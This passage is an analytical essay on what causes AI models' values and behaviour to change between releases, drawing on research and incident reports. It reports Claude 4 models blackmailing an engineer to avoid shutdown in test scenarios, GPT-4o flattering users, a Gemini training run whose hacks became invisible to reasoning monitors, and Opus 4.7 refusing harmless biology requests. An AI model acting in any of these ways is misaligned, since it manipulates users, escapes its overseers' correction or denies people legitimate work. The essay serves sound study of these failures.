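Experiments have not established a typical r for values in large models. Bhatia and colleagues point to related research on feedback loops that entrench social biases and on model collapse, in which models get worse as they train on other models' text. Their own results suggest one way r could exceed 1. DPO strongly amplified support for immigration when the training pairs rewarded it and the model already leaned that way. If an older model chose the better answer in each pair and preferred answers that shared its leaning, its successor could end up leaning further. This is a guess, because in the experiment the researchers decided which answers counted as better.

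There is little evidence that any of this has happened between commercial releases. Anthropic states that its training data includes text from other models, so traits could pass between models this way. OpenAI's account of the goblins in GPT-5.5 is the closest to a documented case, but it concerns a verbal habit. Neither company has described retraining a release without its predecessor's outputs to see whether a value or bias disappeared.

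### Watching side effects appear inside a model

A side effect is easier to catch if researchers can see it forming before it shows clearly in the model's answers. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are one tool for this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains how they work. Researchers start from a plain description of a trait, such as flattery. They record the model's internal activity when it shows the trait and when it does not, and subtract one average from the other:

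> persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

The result is a vector, a direction in the model's internal activity. If activity moves along that direction from one checkpoint to the next, the trait is probably getting stronger, and researchers can look at what the model was learning between those checkpoints. They can also subtract the vector while the model runs to suppress the trait. Kaplan's power-seeking measure works similarly, and in that experiment the internal activity and the behavior changed together.

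Internal measurements need null tests as much as questionnaires do. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracked a refusal circuit, a small group of neurons that can produce refusals on its own, in Llama 3 8B during safety training. The overlap between neighboring checkpoints fell from 98% to 78% over 20 checkpoints. This may not show a mechanism slowly changing, because each search started from the circuit found just before. When the researchers searched one checkpoint several times from scratch, the circuits shared only 26% of their parts. Separate searches on two releases could therefore make an unchanged mechanism look largely reorganized.

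Yu and colleagues also found that three models with no safety training refused between 16% and 48% of the harmful requests in one test. Some of a release's refusals may therefore come from pretraining, and different pretraining data could change them even if the developer kept its safety training the same.

Another approach is to compare the same neuron before and after training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, did this for models deliberately trained to have hidden faults, including subliminally learned traits, and found that it helped an auditor discover them. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a way to identify such a trait from the student model's weight changes without seeing the training data. Both methods need the model from before the training being studied, which outsiders do not have for commercial releases.

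Emergent misalignment, the side effect that worries safety researchers most, occurs when training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025. Kaplan's models, for example, were trained only on medical answers but also became more self-interested. A developer is unlikely to train on harmful advice on purpose, but a carelessly designed reward or a bad batch of data could have a similar, smaller effect.

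### Why Claude 4 blackmailed people in tests

Anthropic used experiments to narrow down why Claude 4 models, in fictional test scenarios, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations: safety training had accidentally rewarded such behavior, training for other skills had produced it as a side effect, or safety training had never covered this kind of situation.

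Researchers now favor the explanation that, where safety training gave no guidance, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of the safety training consisted of ordinary chats, while in the test scenarios the model worked on its own with tools such as email. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. Further safety training with reinforcement learning also reduced the misbehavior, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that this training had caused it.

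A change in a release can thus come from something missing from its training. Anthropic had kept using a training method that worked for chatbots while its models took on a new kind of work. An outsider who compared the training data of two releases would have found nothing new that explained the change.

### Training on the test and training on the reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first tried to remove the fault by training the model on scenarios similar to the tests. They had Claude write thousands of these scenarios, kept only those in which the model behaved well, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them. The table shows how often the model then misbehaved, averaged over three tests (blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime).

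| Training data | Amount of text | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with good behavior | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind, with good behavior and ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behavior alone helped little. The model improved much more when the examples also explained why the behavior was right. Training on advice conversations worked equally well with 1/28 of the text, even though the user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice.

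Claude wrote the advice in several steps, the last of which was to rewrite each answer with the relevant part of its constitution at hand. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19%, almost as high as with no training. Anthropic used Sonnet 4 as the writer because Opus 4 was more prone to the fault. Teacher and student were therefore the same model, which is when hidden traits pass on most easily. Kutasov and colleagues report no sign that this happened, but they tested for known kinds of misbehavior.

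When they selected training examples using scores from the reward model Anthropic used at the time, the result was even worse than the 15% in the table. They think that the reward model, like Claude itself, was poor at recognizing good behavior in such situations. A successor trained on those scores would have inherited the same weakness.

In a second set of experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents instead of conversations, using text about Claude's constitution and stories in which an AI behaves admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was about blackmail. The advantage lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training used only safety tasks, so the experiment does not show whether months of training on coding or other skills would erode it.

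The documents did not fully change the model's self-concept. Its answers were closer to the constitution when it was asked what Claude thinks than when it was asked what "you" think, and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A survey of stated values could therefore show drift between two releases just because its questions said "Claude" for one and "you" for the other.

### How far intended training carries over

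Seven months after this work, Lindsey (2026), writing on behalf of another Anthropic team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues saw both good and poor generalization, which makes the two statements easier to reconcile. Training on scenarios like the tests improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehavior in a broader automated audit, while training on advice did both.

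The same split may have shown up in public releases. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios like the tests. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. On the blackmail test alone, the two models would have looked about equal. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because the two models also differ in size and in much of their training.

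In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten faults in AI models, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, the agents could measure their progress because all ten faults already had public tests, and developers have no such tests for wisdom or candor.

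The best figures from *Teaching Claude Why* should also be discounted somewhat. Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their data and judged them by the same three tests, and the best of many attempts will look somewhat better than it really is. The broader audit helps check for this, but they used an older version of it. Most of their experiments were on small and mid-sized Claude models, and they write that they lack systematic evidence on how the methods work as models grow.

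When a new release scores better on a value its developer trained for, the most informative follow-up is a test that looks nothing like the training. Kutasov and colleagues could choose such a test because they knew what their models were trained on. Outsiders usually have to guess, and a test they believe to be new may closely resemble thousands of examples in the training data.

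## What developers' documents and incident reports reveal about causes

Outsiders who cannot see a model's training data can still read its developer's public documents, which sometimes show whether the developer intended a difference between two models. Testing the models cannot show this. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how each company's models should behave. Developers also publish release notes, some of their system prompts and, after a serious failure, an explanation of what went wrong.

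### How a document can date an intention

A document is strong evidence of deliberate retargeting if the developer wrote it before the release, it describes the particular change, and the measured change goes in the same direction. Suppose a developer adds an instruction to its specification in March for models to ask fewer clarifying questions, and the model released in April asks half as many as the previous one. Coincidence is possible but unlikely. If the developer adds the instruction in May instead, it may only be describing what the model already does.

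A document written before a change can also be evidence that the developer did not intend it. In its February 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI had already told its models not to be sycophantic. This suggests that it did not want GPT-4o to become much more flattering that April.

Many published aims are too general for such a test. Anthropic notes in its study of expressed values that Claude's constitution includes warmth, caution and honesty among the values Claude should express. A warmer release and a more cautious one both fit that description. Anthropic adds that no document can cover every value that might come up in millions of conversations.

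Release notes are more specific, but they leave a lot out. In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT, all under the same name. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it did not proactively announce the April update because it expected a fairly subtle change, and that its release notes contained too little information. The absence of a stated aim in those notes is therefore weak evidence about what OpenAI intended.

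A dated copy of a system prompt shows when that part of the serving stack changed, and it can also reveal what a developer is trying to suppress. Shortly before OpenAI explained in April 2026 why its models kept mentioning goblins, Wired reported on an instruction in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* says the instruction told the model never to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. A developer would have no reason to write this for a model that rarely mentioned goblins, so even before OpenAI's explanation, the instruction was good evidence that the habit existed and that OpenAI did not want it.

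Incident reports come from the company responsible for the incident, and outsiders can rarely check them, so the most credible parts are usually those that embarrass the company.

### A week of flattery from GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing an updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behavior was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

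Within six days, a user who selected GPT-4o could have talked to the old model, the new model, the new model with a revised prompt, and then the old model again. A researcher who tested it on the Wednesday before the update and the Wednesday after would have compared the old model with itself and found no drift.

In its first explanation of the failure, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had adjusted the default personality to feel more intuitive and effective, and had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account of May 2 describes several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

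A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.6 points higher:

> Main signal and one new signal: 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 points in favor of candor
>
> Main signal and both new signals: 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.2 points in favor of flattery

A developer who tests each new signal separately will find that candid answers still score higher, because only the combination of signals reverses that result. OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately before combining them, although it also evaluates the combined model before launch.

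That final evaluation failed for a different reason. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and the results of its other behavioral tests generally looked good. It also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to the training, so a model that had learned to earn approval would do well in them. Some expert testers reported that the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

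The flattery is best explained as a side effect of training meant to improve the model's personality, since OpenAI's specification discouraged flattery. When OpenAI rolled back the update, it found the restored version more balanced, which showed that the update was responsible.

The rollback removed all of the update's changes at once, so it could not show which one caused the sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report training a version without the thumbs signal. It also did not publish sycophancy rates from before and after the update, so the size of the difference is unknown. Some of the flattery may have predated the update, since OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while.

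### New instructions for Grok

xAI's chatbot Grok changed its behavior several times in 2025, partly because its instructions changed. In May, Grok's account on X began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt and started publishing its prompts. The case does not fit neatly under deliberate retargeting or side effect, because someone at the company evidently wanted the change and the company said that it did not.

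The published prompts made the next change easier to date. In early July, xAI added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was posting praise of Hitler, and xAI removed the line. The company later blamed a code change that had given Grok other, outdated instructions, and said the underlying model was not at fault.

The New York Times put a fixed set of political questions to successive versions of Grok. By July 11, answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, while some answers on social issues had moved to the left. The July instruction was specific and preceded the shift to the right, so part of that shift was probably deliberate. Neither the praise of Hitler nor the movement to the left on social issues fits any stated aim.

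xAI also released a new model, Grok 4, on July 9. A comparison of answers from before and after that date can therefore mix a change of instructions with a change of weights. Published prompts offer a way to separate them: a researcher can give one model both the old and the new instructions through the API, then give two models the same instructions. The choice of route matters too. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) covers evaluations of both the API version and the consumer web version, and a test of the first may not detect a change in the instructions of the second.

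### How the goblins spread

OpenAI's account of the goblins comes closer than any other incident report to showing a habit that passed from one model to the next. It began with complaints that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. OpenAI looked for verbal tics and found that "gremlin" had become 52% more common, along with the larger rise in "goblin". The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI noticed where it was concentrated. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, which allows a comparison of rates:

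> Nerdy responses: 66.7 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 26.7
>
> All other responses: 33.3 ÷ 97.5 ≈ 0.34

Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. A habit learned from internet text would have been spread more evenly, so this difference led OpenAI to examine the Nerdy reward.

This concentration can also mislead anyone who counts goblins over time. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. If Nerdy users then received the same kind of answers as everyone else, the figures above imply that total mentions would fall by about two thirds without any change to the model's weights.

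GPT-5.5 may have learned the habit from an earlier model, but OpenAI does not identify the model that wrote the goblin examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. GPT-5.5 had also started training before OpenAI discovered the cause, so the faulty reward may have produced the habit in GPT-5.5 directly, as it had in the earlier model. Both the examples and the reward may have contributed.

OpenAI then removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. This was a sensible repair, but if the next model rarely mentions goblins, nobody will know which change was responsible. To find out, a developer would have to train one version with only the reward removed and another with only the data filtered.

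Filtering works here because the habit consists of particular words. The list of words still had to grow, because raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons turned out to be part of the same habit, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A filter would be much less useful against a tendency that is transmitted through data unrelated to it, as in the experiments on subliminal learning.

OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction against goblins. Anyone can use it to compare how the same weights behave with and without that line of the system prompt. Outsiders can rarely separate the effects of the model from those of the serving stack so cleanly.

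### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

In the cases so far, users could see the fault. Google has described one in which the most obvious measure improved while the behavior got worse. It concerns reward hacking, which means earning a good score through a shortcut that does not properly do the task. During one training run, a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was small and not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains the results, which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

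| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks never mentioned in the reasoning | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The first row alone would suggest that the model had largely stopped cheating. To see what may have happened, take 100 hacks at the start of training and assume that their number grew by 26%, in line with the second row:

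> Start: 11.2 silent + 88.8 mentioned = 100 hacks
>
> End: 45.9 silent + 80.1 mentioned = 126 hacks

On this assumption, silent hacks quadrupled. Hacks that the model mentioned in its reasoning fell by only about 10%, while its use of suspicious terms fell by 61%, so it probably still referred to many of its shortcuts, but more briefly or in other words. A monitor that searches for those terms would have recorded a large improvement, and one that counts admitted hacks would have recorded a small one, but one that inspects the solutions would have recorded that the behavior got worse.

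The figures are estimates, because features associated with hacking don't prove that it occurred. But the cause is clearer than in most cases, because Google had a similar run for comparison. In that run, the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports the explanation that the change was a side effect of the misplaced penalty.

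If the model from the start of the run had been the old release and the model from the end had been the new one, an outsider comparing their reasoning would have reported that the new release was more honest in its work. Developers often check written reasoning for deception or awareness of being tested, so any training that affects the reasoning can distort those measures too.

Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its reasoning better than any current model, but that nobody knew this when it came out because the benchmark for it did not exist yet. A trait that first appears in test results may therefore have been present for several releases. The only way to tell is to run the new test on the older models while they are still available.

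### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations for a measured change lead to different predictions, which researchers can check:

| Explanation | What should be true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited error | The fault appears in the older model's outputs or grades, and disappears when the developer trains without them | Possibly the goblins in GPT-5.5 |
| Deliberate retargeting | The change matches a specific aim that the developer stated beforehand | Part of Grok's shift to the right in July 2025 |
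| Side effect | The change follows a new training ingredient, and disappears without it | GPT-4o's flattery; hidden shortcuts in Google's run |
| Measurement artifact | The change vanishes when both versions answer the same prompts with the same settings, on the same date, with the same judge | A test whose AI judge changed between releases |

Researchers should usually check for an artifact first, since rerunning a test takes little effort and needs no help from the developer. A rerun removes differences in the conditions, but it can't fix a badly chosen question. For example, rerunning the 2023 test of GPT-4's skill with prime numbers on the same 500 primes would have shown the same apparent collapse, and only testing composite numbers revealed the problem. A judge that makes more mistakes about one version than about the other would also produce the same false difference every time.

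The other explanations can be true at the same time. GPT-4o's flattery was a side effect of a deliberate update, and an old bias can grow when new training rewards it. Content filters need separate treatment because they can change behavior without any training. A stricter filter is a deliberate change to the product, but it goes further than intended if it also blocks harmless requests.

### Why did Claude Opus 4.7 become more cautious?

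Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are a useful pair for trying out the table because two independent studies suggest that 4.7 is more cautious. RefusalBench found that 4.7 refused harmless biology requests far more often than 4.6 did, and Anthropic's study of expressed values found a shift of a third of a standard deviation toward caution.

A measurement artifact is unlikely to explain both findings, because it would take two separate errors in the same direction. Weidener and colleagues gave both versions the same test in the same month, with the same outside judges, which meets the table's conditions, and the difference remained. Anthropic's study is more open to bias, since users chose their model and Claude labeled the answers. But a bias in Claude's labels could not have affected RefusalBench, nor could an unlucky choice of biology prompts have affected conversations on Claude.ai.

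The studies may still have found two different changes. RefusalBench counted requests that Claude declined, while Anthropic's study recorded the values Claude expressed in conversations, where Opus 4.7 stood out for things like unprompted warnings about risk. A filter can block a question about protein design, but it cannot make the model warn a user about a business plan. A model that adds such warnings might also answer every question about proteins, so each finding needs its own explanation.

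A stricter filter looks like the most likely cause of the refusals. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had closely matching refusal rates in RefusalBench, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused almost the same share of requests, at 32.3% of the benign ones and 91.5% of the borderline ones. Yet Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 differed clearly in Anthropic's study, where Sonnet was the warmer of the two. Models with different characters would be unlikely to refuse at such similar rates by their own judgment, but a shared filter would produce this result.

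However, some evidence suggests that a filter reading only the user's request did not cause all the refusals. When Weidener and colleagues tried four other system prompts on a smaller set of requests, Opus 4.7's refusal rate on benign requests ranged from 83.3% to 100%, and Sonnet 4.6's from 41.7% to 61.7%. The system prompt would not affect a filter that reads only the user's request, so the model may have made some of the decisions itself, or the filter may have reacted to differences in the model's answers.

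The kind of request that Opus 4.7 newly refused does not show whether a filter or a more cautious model caused the refusals. Of the 23 prompts, 16 asked for help designing binders, new proteins or sequences for harmless human targets. A simple list of dangerous organisms would not catch these, but either a filter trained to recognize design work or a more cautious model could. Weidener and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training on human feedback can make models too conservative in ambiguous areas. The new refusals would then be a side effect of training.

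A filter does not explain the warnings, so three explanations remain. One is that Anthropic wanted more caution. The constitution is not enough to confirm this, because it names both caution and warmth. Anthropic also wrote that it does not yet understand why such shifts happen, which would be odd if it had ordered this one. That is only weak evidence against a deliberate change, since the people who measured the values may not have set the training targets.

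A side effect seems more likely to me than a direct order would be, if "order" means a decision to raise caution as such.

Anthropic's staff describe Opus 4.7 as relatively transparent, honest and humble. If the company trained for those qualities, more frequent warnings could be a side effect, because a model that readily admits uncertainty has more to warn about. GPT-4o's flattery was similarly a side effect of an intended change.

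The remaining possibility is an inherited error, in which an older model pushed its successor toward caution by grading its answers. A grader that scores answers with warnings slightly higher will reward them thousands of times, and the new model can end up more cautious than the grader. Simple copying does not explain the caution, because Opus 4.6 leaned toward deference and a copy would have done the same.

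### What Anthropic would have to publish

The cause of the refusals would be easier to determine. Anthropic could publish how both versions respond to the 23 prompts with the filters off. If Opus 4.7 still refused a prompt, that would suggest its weights caused the refusal. Otherwise, the filter would be the likely cause.

To test for retargeting, outsiders would need dated records of how Anthropic's training targets changed between the two releases, and the Claude.ai system prompts from the weeks when the conversations took place. A note written before the release of Opus 4.7 in which Anthropic called for more warnings would be strong evidence of retargeting. If the company had called only for more honesty, the shift would more likely be a side effect. The system prompts would show whether the website's instructions caused part of the shift.

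Results from different stages of training would narrow down the causes further. In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, Google DeepMind researchers gave only-pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash supervised fine-tuning (SFT) but no later training. They compared these with the production models on ethical dilemmas, over-refusal, harmful answers, cheating at programming tasks and 50,000 anonymized user prompts. The results were very similar, so later stages such as reinforcement learning seem to have added little to these traits. Google DeepMind warns against assuming the same of other model families or future Gemini versions.

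That experiment could not separate pretraining from fine-tuning, because every model in it had both. Anthropic could separate them by exchanging the ingredients of its two releases:

| | Fine-tuning data from 4.6 | Fine-tuning data from 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network of 4.6 | As cautious as 4.6? | More cautious if the data is the cause |
| Pretrained network of 4.7 | More cautious if the network is the cause | As cautious as 4.7? |

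If both releases started from the same pretrained network, the two rows would be identical and Anthropic could rule out pretraining. If neither exchange reproduced the shift, the cause would probably be a later stage or a combination of network and data.

Testing whether 4.7 inherited an error from earlier Claude models would require one more comparison. Anthropic would train a version of 4.7 without the answers and grades those models had supplied. If that version lost its extra caution, the older models would be the source. Replacing their material with human work would be expensive, and leaving it out would also change the amount of training. A cheaper first step would be to have people grade a sample of the same answers. If the Claude grader preferred warnings and the human graders did not, the Claude grader's preference would be a likely cause.
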